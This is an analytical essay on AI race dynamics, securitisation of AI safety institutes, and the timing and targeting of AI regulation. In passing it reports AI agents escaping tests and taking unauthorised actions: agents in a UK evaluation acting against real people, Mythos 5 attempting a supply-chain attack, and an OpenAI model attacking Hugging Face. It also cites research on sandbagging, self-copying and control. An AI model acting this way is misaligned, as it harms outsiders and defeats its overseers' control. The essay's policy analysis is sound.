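Suppose V = 100, I = 10, π = 0.8, S = 0 and D = 500. Going first has an expected payoff of −30, which is worse than if nobody deployed AGI. Following has an expected payoff of −100, so each state would rather go first. Making the catastrophe ten times worse lowers both payoffs by 900 and leaves the difference at 70. With the other values fixed, a state prefers going first to following once V exceeds 12.5, but going first has a positive expected payoff only once V exceeds 137.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region".

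In a nuclear standoff, a state that holds back can expect the peace to continue, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. The follower in Tan's model has no such option, because the model compares going first with letting the rival go first, at the same moment and with the same level of safety. If waiting might lead the rival to wait too, the size of the catastrophe matters again. If q is the probability that the rival deploys anyway, and the payoff is zero when nobody deploys, then waiting is worth −100q in the example, and going first is better only if q is above 30%. If D is 5,000, q must be above 93%. The size of the catastrophe therefore cancels out only when a state is nearly certain that its rival will not hold back, and states in a trust dilemma would try to change that certainty.

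Tan shows that a state has an extra reason to hurry if it believes it is safer than its rival, which he calls the saviour premium. The premium equals D multiplied by the difference in safety. It grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the governments that worry most about AI may race hardest. The table applies his payoffs to the same example and adds the case where a state believes its rival is safer.

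| Situation | Going first | Following | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal safety, D = 500 | −30 | −100 | 70 |
| Equal safety, D = 5,000 | −930 | −1,000 | 70 |
| Rival 70% safe, D = 500 | −30 | −150 | 120 |
| Rival 70% safe, D = 5,000 | −930 | −1,500 | 570 |
| Rival 90% safe, D = 500 | −30 | −50 | 20 |
| Rival 90% safe, D = 5,000 | −930 | −500 | −430 |
| Prize split equally, D = 500 | −70 | −60 | −10 |

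A public safety project could slow a foreign rival if that rival feared a catastrophe enough and believed the project was much safer than its own. Governments seldom believe this of their adversaries, and each side is more likely to regard its own project as the responsible one.

The same model shows how a race can cancel out gains in safety. Tan assumes that π rises with the time spent on safety research. If the prize stays at 100 and the cost at 10, each state is willing to go first as soon as π reaches 10%. Research that makes AI safe twice as fast would halve the time needed to reach 10%, so AGI would arrive sooner and be just as dangerous. If the prize is still growing, it would be smaller at the earlier date, so states would require a somewhat higher π and part of the safety gain would remain. Economists call this risk compensation, as when drivers with better brakes go faster. *Safety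 Not Guaranteed*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, addresses the problem for competing states. A government that publishes safety research may therefore get less protection from it than the research could provide, unless something also limits the pace of the race.

Tan doubts that a voluntary pause or even a limited disaster would stop the race, because neither changes the payoffs. He suggests sharing the prize by treaty, or making the first mover pay an additional penalty if its AI causes a catastrophe. In a strict winner-takes-all race, his thresholds imply that the penalty would have to be as large as the shared loss, although the liability formula in his December 2025 draft gives zero, apparently because of an algebra error. No court could collect a penalty that large from a nuclear power after a catastrophe, so states would have to agree on collateral beforehand.

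### What happened when the rival was not there

The Manhattan Project began largely because scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. German authorities decided against a full-scale bomb programme in 1942, but the Allies did not know this. In November 1944 the American intelligence mission Alsos reached Strasbourg and found the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, which indicated that Germany was not close to having a bomb.

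Work continued, partly because the project had acquired other purposes. In September 1944, two months before the discovery in Strasbourg, Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined to deter Germany, left Los Alamos at the end of the year. In a 1985 essay he recalled that many colleagues stayed because they wanted to see whether their calculations were right, some because they hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others because they feared for their careers.

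This history supports the worry that a project can outlive the threat that justified it, and that better intelligence about a rival may come too late to matter. It also shows how a secret project can create a new competitor. AI Frontiers notes that spies passed information from the Manhattan Project to foreign powers, and the American monopoly lasted only until 1949. The comparison is limited because the bomb was a weapon from the start and the United States was at war with Germany and Japan. A project founded for safety in peacetime might be easier to stop, though careers and curiosity would also give its staff reasons to continue.

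### What only states can do

Only governments can make treaties, use intelligence services to check that others comply, and punish those that don't. Companies can promise each other restraint, but they cannot bind a foreign state or inspect its military data centres. This is the strongest reason to involve governments, even for someone who expects a national AGI project to go badly.

AI Frontiers proposes that the United States and China combine several kinds of verification. Intelligence agencies would watch energy use and construction, outside auditors would check computing use and model designs, and mechanisms built into chips would help enforce the limits. The checks need not be perfect if both sides strongly prefer restraint. In the extension of Tan's model above, a state waits when it thinks its rival is more than 70% likely to hold back. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, that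 threshold falls to 7%.

Verification may work less well near the end of a race. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm a leader that learns its rival is far behind, but a lagging state that learns the leader is about to finish might deploy an unsafe system in desperation. According to AI Frontiers, a superintelligence project would stand out from normal AI development, but companies now plan enormous data centres too, which could also make monitoring harder. Rendall and colleagues share Belfield's worry that better algorithms could make giant data centres unnecessary.

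Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose making military uses of AI recognisable instead of trying to control AI as a whole. Their "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would require verifiable watermarks, distinct hardware or particular safety protocols in military systems. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, including access to government contracts. Rendall and colleagues place more hope in joint safety research, which might succeed even if states never agree on limits. Such research would make it more likely that whoever deploys superintelligence first knows how to make it pursue the intended goals. A government with its own testers and safety researchers could contribute to this work.

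### The US-China dialogue of 2026

The two governments have started with a much smaller step than limiting development. On 25 September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) also quotes the Chinese announcement, which has nearly the same content but calls the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

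Bessent described the plans in a speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, and he wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. An incident channel could help. If an AI system escaped from an American company's test and attacked a Chinese bank, for example, Washington could quickly explain that it had not ordered the attack. But China would not learn from the channel what a secret American project was for, and the channel would not slow either country's AI development.

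Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Neither government has publicly explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two governments would have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. The agreement covers only the use of AI in war, so even full compliance would not restrict the race to build more capable models.

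The United States and China continued to compete as they negotiated. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in overseas data centres. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which is close to Aschenbrenner's argument. Trump's position was unclear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations. At the Shenzhen summit, however, he declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two presidents are expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which is their next chance to put the military understanding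 in writing.

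## How security aims can displace safety work

A government that sees a foreign AI programme as a threat will want its own AI institutions to help counter it. An institute founded to prevent accidents may then spend more time on spies, hackers and weapons. Whether safety suffers depends on what the institute stops doing and who can still check its work.

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde called the process behind such shifts securitisation. Someone with authority, such as a minister, declares that a threat endangers the survival of something people value, such as the state. If the audience accepts the claim, the speaker can take emergency measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secrecy or rule by decree. If it doesn't, the speaker has made only a "securitising move". A threat doesn't have to be real to be securitised,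 and governments can handle real threats through ordinary law. The three generally preferred to keep issues in ordinary politics, where people can argue about them, but accepted that some emergencies call for more.

By this standard, a clear sign that AI has been securitised is that officials claim powers or withhold information in ways they could not have justified before. A new name or a new cyber team does not securitise AI.

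### How safety work gets crowded out

Security aims can displace safety work most simply through the budget. For example, an institute might have £60 million a year and spend half on security and half on preventing accidents. If the government gives it another £20 million, along with new security duties that cost £35 million, its budget rises by a third, but the money for preventing accidents falls from £30 million to £15 million. Staff may be harder to replace than money, because classified work requires security clearances that many foreign researchers cannot get.

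Security officials also tend to look for adversaries. They can easily justify testing whether a model would help a terrorist make a pathogen. But a model that deceives its own developers has no enemy behind it, so security agencies may not see testing for deception as their job. Some tests do serve both security and safety. Testers normally run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment. Testing whether an agent can break out serves both aims because a hacker could exploit that ability, and the agent might also use it without instructions.

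Outside researchers cannot help with a classified model or correct a classified test, so a flawed test might stay in use for years. Officials may have good reason to classify the details of an attack, but classification can also hide poor work.

Rivalry can also change how much risk officials will accept. Like a company in a race, a government may skip a worthwhile test because it fears the delay would help a rival. Its decision then depends on the size of the rival's advantage. Nobody can measure that advantage, and some of the people who estimate it stand to benefit from a high figure.

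### What security laws did to pathogen research

Biology offers measured evidence of how security law affects a research field. After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act and, in 2002, a bioterrorism preparedness act. These laws tightened control over "select agents", the dangerous pathogens and toxins on a government list. Laboratories that held them had to register, and their staff had to pass background checks. Critics feared that the rules would drive scientists out of the field.

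Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez, Veloso and colleagues (2010) looked for such effects in a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They counted papers, authors and collaborations between institutions in research on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after the laws. They compared this with research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that was not a select agent.

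After 2002 the field produced more papers a year, attracted more new authors and involved more organisations. Research did not become concentrated in a few gatekeeper institutions, although some had expected it to. American collaboration with foreign scientists increased on Ebola but shrank in anthrax research that did not require live, virulent bacteria. Author turnover also rose, which did not happen in the *Klebsiella* research.

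The largest harm was a loss of efficiency. Select-agent research came to cost roughly two to five times as much American research funding per paper. Output could still rise because the government was spending far more. For instance, if funding rose tenfold and the cost per paper fivefold, the number of papers would double.

The laws may not explain all of the extra cost. Biodefence spending surged in the same years, and some of it probably went to new laboratories and medical products, which yield few papers at first. A count of papers cannot show whether the rules prevented a theft or an accident, which was their purpose. AI also differs because its researchers need access to software and computing power, often held by private companies, instead of a physical organism. But the study shows that a field can grow under security rules while producing less for the money spent. Staff numbers and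 publication lists would not reveal a similar loss at a government AI institute.

### Britain's institute after its change of name

Britain's AI Safety Institute started with a wide remit. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (November 2023), the UK government promised research on risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), it said the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

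Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It also gained a criminal misuse team, shared with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

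Critics reacted the same day. LBC's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* (2025) reported fears that the government was pivoting from safety to national security. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation often critical of the AI industry, interpreted the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning to military use of frontier AI.

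Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and told the UK Parliament that the new name reflected the team's long-standing priorities. Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department would handle bias through other programmes. He added that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that Britain could not ignore this. The risk of losing control of AI therefore stayed within the institute's remit.

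The institute's publications mostly support him. AISI's list of blog posts goes back to February 2024, and no post from before the renaming presents research on bias. Its first technical post, in May 2024, covered models' cyber, chemical and biological abilities, the strength of their safeguards, and AI agents. Kyle removed a subject that the institute had promised to study but had done little public work on.

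Work on dangerous behaviour by the models themselves became more prominent. At least 15 posts between April 2025 and October 2026 focus on it, compared with a few in the year before the renaming. They cover whether models can copy themselves or would sabotage safety research, and how to detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. The institute also released ControlArena, a set of tools for experiments on controlling untrustworthy AI. In February 2026 its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, announced its first 60 grants, and total funding reached £27 million. Cyber research expanded at the same time, and a list of posts cannot show how the institute divided its staff between the two.

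The number of researchers also rose. By February 2024, the AI Safety Institute had recruited 23 technical researchers and aimed for 50 to 60 by the end of the year. By mid-2026, AISI had more than 100 technical staff and listed alignment, control and autonomy among its research areas. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ. Other senior staff came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025) described the new name as a sign of a clearer and more focused remit and reported that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models.

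The institute's budget was less secure until recently. The science department's plans (DSIT, 2025) gave it £66 million for 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30, a 9% cut before inflation, although the department described the money as enough to maintain current operations. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) then promised an additional £120 million. The same package gave £295 million to biosecurity and cyber defence, so security spending grew by more, but not at the institute's expense.

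Some of the new security money will pay for safety work. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the government set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue. An agent that harms people against its developer's intentions is a safety problem, even if a security unit investigates it.

The institute also entered into more voluntary arrangements with companies. By February 2024 it had begun testing models before release, and it later signed or deepened partnerships with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and others. The Google DeepMind agreement covers shared data and joint publications, including work on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer.

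In 2026, during one of the institute's routine cyber evaluations, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident, and in October it published an investigation into why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software they rely on. It also described changes to its own security. The evaluation was meant to protect the public from hackers but had put outsiders at risk, and other testers could learn from the account. An institute fully governed by security aims would have had an easy excuse to classify the incident.

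### America's institute after its change of name

The American institute had a smaller budget and changed in a more hostile political climate. The Commerce Department announced it in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) describes the work the institute did under its old name. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. It also set up a consortium of more than 280 organisations to develop guidelines and standards.

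Even when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, the US institute tested mainly for capabilities that concern national security. In November 2024, it and its British counterpart published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering biology, cyber-attacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. Testers got past the safeguards with publicly known techniques. A month later, the two institutes published joint tests of OpenAI's o1 in the same areas except safeguards.

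In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *AI governance at a crossroads*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, the AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye welcomed the change as a move towards fewer safety worries and more innovation. He accused the old institute of being dominated by "woke ideologies", a charge that fits poorly with its published tests of AI models' weapons and hacking abilities. He reported that the centre would remain at NIST, represent the United States on standards, and evaluate both American and foreign models.

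CAISI still does some technical testing. In July 2026 it and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which found that the model trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability. The assessment was security research, but it also informed the public about how dangerous a widely available model might be. The evidence that CAISI studies loss of control is weaker than the evidence that AISI does, since AISI has published many examples of such work.

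Funding may matter more than an institute's name. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the American agency's budget at $10 million a year. At $1.30 to the pound, Britain's £66 million was more than eight times as much. Laye also noted that NIST had lost many employees since February 2025. A small institute that must evaluate foreign rivals and represent the country on standards has little money or staff left to study why models misbehave.

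But the focus on security may also have saved the institute. Brookings argued in March 2025 that the administration should preserve it to assess "specific, realistic risks" to national security and public safety, and dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity as a distraction. An administration that wanted fewer rules could accept an agency with that focus. A narrower institute may be better for safety than none, because a government without testing staff would have nobody to notice an unexpected safety problem.

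### Rivalry as an argument against domestic rules

Security aims can affect companies that never work with a government institute, because they change the debate over regulation. They can lead to what *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should give up safety oversight to stay ahead of its rivals. On this view, each month gained does more for national security than oversight could do by preventing any danger. If every leading country reasons this way, each removes its own safeguards and all become less safe.

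Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, shows how American politicians and companies use competition with China and national security to argue against AI regulation. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI told the government that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but it did not become law.

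Rivalry can also support oversight. Anthropic urged the government to remove barriers to rapid AI deployment, but also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly. The security argument tends to support rules aimed at foreign adversaries and dangerous capabilities more than rules that protect consumers or workers.

China provides a partial parallel. A draft of its 2023 rules on generative AI would have required companies to obtain a licence. The final version dropped this requirement but kept security assessments, algorithm registration and strict content control. Abiri admits that the evidence for Beijing's motives is circumstantial, since its internal debates are not public. The government may have wanted economic growth as much as an advantage over the United States.

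Abiri argues that deregulation for security makes sense only if speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow companies down substantially, and a faster country is also a safer one. He considers all three assumptions false. Against the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

Releasing models faster does not lengthen a country's lead over a rival that copies them. If China can reproduce each American model six months after release, dropping a testing rule that delays release by two months brings both the American model and the copy forward by two months. The lead is still six months, but both models have had less testing.

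More recent evidence suggests that powerful abilities do spread quickly. In July 2026, AISI found that two downloadable Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. But cyber tests measure only one area, and a lead of a few months could still matter if AI progress became very fast.

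Fast diffusion also weakens the case for purely domestic rules. If a dangerous ability appears in foreign models within months, an American rule can delay the danger but not prevent it, unless other countries adopt similar rules. The delay may still give hospitals or banks valuable time to fix their software.

For the second assumption, Abiri draws on research into environmental regulation, which has generally found small effects on competitiveness and some gains in innovation. That evidence shows that regulation need not seriously harm an industry, but the burden of an AI rule depends on its details. A requirement to report serious incidents would be a small burden for a frontier developer, while a licence that took a year to obtain could keep the developer out of the market for several generations of models. A government can reject the idea that all regulation helps China and still find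 that a particular rule's burden outweighs the protection it provides.

### Military urgency and safety standards

A related concern is that armed forces will adopt AI before anyone has shown that it is safe enough. In the AI Now paper *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West argue that talk of an arms race is weakening the standards that have governed dangerous technology since the Cold War. They compare today's AI policy with the work of Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and helped found modern risk analysis.

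In Starr's approach, engineers estimated how often a system would fail and how many people it would harm, and the public, through elected representatives and regulators, decided how much harm was tolerable. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the routine risks that people already accept. Khlaaf and West object that AI companies now do both, measuring the dangers of their own models and choosing the thresholds for acting on them.

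Traditional standards set numbers for these thresholds. On one widely used scale, a safety system at the lowest level may fail in up to 10% of the cases where it is needed, and one at the highest level in up to 0.01%. An AI tool that failed to recognise a civilian vehicle 5% of the time would therefore meet only the lowest level. A general test of knowledge or reasoning would not reveal this failure rate. Engineers have to measure it by testing the tool in the conditions where soldiers will use it.

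Khlaaf and West describe a weaker approach at the US Defense Department's Task Force Lima, which studied how the military could use generative AI. They say the task force evaluated models' general capabilities instead of applying traditional safety methods, and that a unit for rapid experiments then replaced it. They also report that the Navy's chief information officer warned that commercial models had inherent security vulnerabilities and were not recommended for operational use. They add that secrecy makes the problem worse, since companies conceal how they built their models and the military conceals how it uses them.

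This is strong criticism of the testing methods, but using a different method does not prove that commanders accepted more danger. A unit that runs rapid experiments may still refuse to use a tool in combat. The stronger point is that without an agreed threshold, nobody outside the military can tell whether it made the right choice.

Khlaaf and West are less persuasive when they dismiss the study of autonomous misbehaviour as speculative. They wrote in April 2025, and the following year AI agents at Britain's institute acted against real people and organisations without authorisation. Traditional safety engineers study how a system might fail in a known setting, and their work remains essential for weapons and power plants. But they cannot easily assign a failure rate to a general-purpose agent that may invent its own way of completing a task. Studying the agent's behaviour before deployment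 can reveal hazards that engineers would otherwise leave out of their calculations.

### Dividing the powers that security creates

Some security risks are real, so a government cannot protect safety work just by keeping security agencies away from it. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argues in *Locked Down* that governments will take more control of frontier AI even if critics object. He points to models that can attack critical infrastructure and to an OpenAI model that broke out of testing and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. He expects states to defend their monopoly on force as similar abilities spread to freely downloadable models.

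His account fits the original meaning of securitisation better than either institute's new name does. He says the US administration stopped Anthropic from widening access to one of its projects, told OpenAI to delay a series of models, and forced Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market with export controls. Companies often complied before any law required it because they feared something worse. An executive order also directs the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency, to define which models raise national security concerns. In October 2026, Trump named the director of national intelligence to head a new Super Intelligence Force.

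Leicht expects such powers to grow gradually. An agency that sees a model before release can delay the release by testing for longer, without formally blocking it. If the agency classifies its findings, it can also claim that only intelligence officials know enough to decide. Outside researchers would then struggle to challenge a mistake, and officials might sacrifice safety to deploy a useful model quickly.

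He recommends distributing these powers instead of abolishing them. Civilian agencies such as CAISI should take part alongside the intelligence services, and Congress should pass a basic law before a crisis leads it to hand more authority to the president. Independent evaluators should be capable enough that the government cannot plausibly claim to be the only competent judge. He cites CAISI's recovery from near-closure as evidence that officials will turn to a civilian body if it is good enough. He admits that a determined government could override all these safeguards.

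Like outside testing, distribution gives thieves more targets. It may also slow the response to an attack, because several agencies have to agree. A government could limit these problems by letting one agency act in an emergency and requiring it to explain its actions to the others soon afterwards.

Britain's institute partly matches what Leicht wants. It belongs to a civilian department, works with intelligence and defence agencies, and publishes much of its research. But its access to models depends on voluntary agreements with companies, and a minister redefined its priorities in a speech.

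## Why government attention can produce poorly targeted rules

A minister can redirect an institute with a speech, but more people shape a rule that binds companies. Typically, voters, journalists or rival politicians demand action after an alarming incident. Officials turn to an existing proposal or power because designing a new one takes months. Legislators amend the proposal until it can pass, and an agency later decides what the text means in practice. The resulting rule may not address the danger that prompted it, even if everyone involved meant well.

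### From an incident to a rule

The American response to Anthropic's Mythos model followed the early part of this path within weeks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington research organisation, recounts what happened. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House, which had been trying to remove AI rules, briefly considered a government review of powerful models before release. Its June executive order created only a voluntary scheme. On 12 June the government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and a related model, Fable.

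Export control had the advantage that it already existed, but citizenship is a poor way to predict who is dangerous. The directive would exclude a Canadian hospital's security team that wanted to repair its software, but not an American criminal.

Governments that lack AI expertise are more likely to write poorly targeted rules. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) reports that private AI salaries can exceed government ones by orders of magnitude, and that slow hiring makes the expertise gap harder to close. An agency without its own experts has to rely on what companies tell it or adapt a rule written for something else.

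Politicians also pay more attention to harms they can see. *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024), an essay against government control of AI, describes a Senate hearing in May 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted a warning by OpenAI's Sam Altman that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs. Other senators asked about royalties for local news media and for the country singer Garth Brooks. These are legitimate concerns, and the people affected can vote and complain, while a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet has no victims to put pressure on politicians.

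Even legislators who want to prevent a catastrophe cannot measure danger directly, so they regulate something they can measure, such as the computing power or money spent on training. Suppose a law covers models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability each year. After three years, a developer could match the weakest model originally covered with an eighth of the computing power, and the law would not cover the new model.

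California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock note that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading reasoning model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have changed the threshold quickly, but changing it in the statute would have required a new bill. Winter and Bullock concede that the fixed figure probably reassured start-ups that the law would not apply to them.

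*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the governor commissioned after the veto, calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary. It recommends that legislators first decide what a threshold is for, and then provide a way to change both the threshold's value and what it measures.

Without such a mechanism, a rule can stay in force after the reasons for it no longer apply. Winter and Bullock cite the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which regulated digital home taping just before personal computers changed how people copied music. A 1999 federal appeals court ruling supports their example. The court held that the Act did not cover the Rio, an early MP3 player, because the Rio copied music from computer hard drives.

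### Learning before release or learning from use

If early rules tend to be poorly targeted, a government might do better to wait and learn. Whether companies should also wait before deploying AI depends on how people discover its harms.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may or may not lead to a disaster. As time passes without one, the estimated probability, μ, falls:

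rate of change of μ = −λμ(1 − μ)

Here λ is the rate at which the disaster arrives, if there is going to be one. When it happens, some sectors cannot switch back, and the damage grows with the technology's power. A sector should therefore adopt the technology only once the extra output outweighs the expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster.

Faster progress in a new technology can justify starting to adopt it earlier but finishing later. In the paper's numerical example, the initial chance of disaster is 20%, a disaster takes 20 years on average to appear, and half of the adopting sectors cannot switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years, because the potential damage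 also grows faster. But the paper's formula implies that the first sectors should adopt after about nine years in the faster case, compared with 18 in the slower one.

Companies adopt the technology too soon in this model because they bear only part of the damage. A uniform tax slows adoption in every sector but doesn't change which sectors adopt first. For instance, a social media company might profit from AI disinformation that harms democracy and so adopt early, even though its sector should be among the last. Acemoglu and Lensman show that temporarily banning adoption in the most dangerous sectors can be better than leaving companies alone. However, regulators would need to know roughly which sectors those are.

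The model assumes that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, examines the opposite case, in which harms come to light only through use. There are two periods. AI brings a benefit of b in each period and, if it is harmful, also does damage of d, which is larger. The chance of noticing the harm in the first period equals the share of possible uses that adopt AI. If society can withdraw AI afterwards, full adoption in the first period has an expected value of:

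b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

The last term is the benefit of continuing if AI proves harmless, and δ is the weight given to the second period. Full adoption is worthwhile when:

μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

The denominator in Gans's January 2024 manuscript has a minus sign that does not follow from his payoff. With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, the correct limit is 39%. It would be 25% with no chance to learn. The table applies his assumptions to these values.

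| Chance that AI is harmful | First-period adoption without learning | Learning from use, AI can be withdrawn | Learning from use, AI cannot be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 28% | 0% | 100% | 42% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When society cannot withdraw AI, the chance to learn makes an optimist more cautious and a mild pessimist more willing to experiment. A rule that delays every use of AI would be too strict for some uses and too lax for others.

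Which model fits depends on the harm. A testing institute can check before release whether an AI system helps people make a pathogen, and a mistake could be irreversible, so delay makes sense. Laboratory tests reveal much less about how AI will affect schools. Gans points out that AI might discourage students by making assessment harder, but might also give them personalised lessons, and the overall effect depends on how people adapt. Officials would probably learn more from a trial in a few schools than from another year of laboratory tests, provided the schools could stop using the system.

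### Waiting while the industry grows

Both models assume that once a government knows the right rule, it can still impose it. Callander (2025) questions this in *Regulating AI*. He agrees with Gans that people learn about AI mostly by using it, but adds that wider use gives the industry more political power, so a regulator who waits to learn more also faces stronger opposition.

According to Callander, an industry's power depends on how many votes it can deliver, how sympathetic the public is to its message, how much money it has, and where its supporters live. He cites the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US elections. The first AI companies to gain such power could press for standards that suit their own technology. Later companies would then have a reason to copy that technology, even if another approach were safer.

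Suppose a regulator who acts now has a 30% chance of choosing the right rule and a 90% chance of getting it passed. That gives a 27% chance of success. After three years, both chances might be 60%, for a combined 36%. After six years, the regulator might have an 85% chance of choosing the right rule but only a 30% chance of getting it passed, for a combined chance of about 26%. With these invented figures, the regulator should wait a few years, but not until the evidence is complete.

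Callander would change the second probability, the chance of imposing the rule, by having Congress give a specific agency authority over AI in advance. The agency then wouldn't need a new political victory each time it learned something. If this kept the chance of imposing the rule at 60% after six years, the overall chance of success would rise to 51%. He also suggests separating the companies with the most money from those with many jobs and a popular message, so that no single group has every source of power. He admits that the industry might capture the agency.

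His chapter is an argument rather than a statistical test, and one industry's campaign spending is weak evidence for a general rule. Growth can also create opponents, such as workers who fear for their jobs or residents who object to data centres, so an AI industry could become richer without becoming harder to regulate.

### When restraining unsafe developers helps

A well-timed rule is still poorly targeted if it restrains companies that should go ahead. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers take W steps to reach a prize, B. At each step they also share a smaller benefit, b. Safe developers pay a cost, c, and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers avoid that cost and move at a faster speed, s, but with probability p a setback wipes out their gains. They also lose the benefit from any step at which their unsafe conduct is discovered.

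Each developer's strategy is to always be safe, always be unsafe, or start safe and then copy its rival's last move. The model repeatedly pairs developers in a simulated population, where they tend to imitate whoever earns more. The more profitable strategy therefore spreads over time, even if it leaves everyone worse off.

If the race is short, the final prize matters far more than the benefits along the way. Two safe developers each expect half the prize. Two unsafe developers share it too, but reach it s times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − p. They are better off being safe if s(1 − p) is less than 1, so that:

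p > 1 − 1/s

But a developer who stays safe against an unsafe rival gets almost nothing. Taking this into account, safety spreads by imitation only if:

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

With s = 1.5, these limits are 33% and 78%. Restraining unsafe developers helps between them, where all developers would do better if they were all safe, but imitation makes them unsafe. Above 78%, developers become safe without a rule. Below 33%, enforced safety makes them worse off, because they lose more from delay than they would from setbacks. The range in which restraint helps widens with more developers, since one unsafe competitor is enough to leave the rest worse off.

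In a long race, the benefits at each step matter more than the distant prize, and safe conduct usually spreads by itself. How often unsafe developers get caught then matters more than how fast they are. Han and colleagues find that in some cases where risk is low or moderate, developers are too cautious and less monitoring would increase the benefits.

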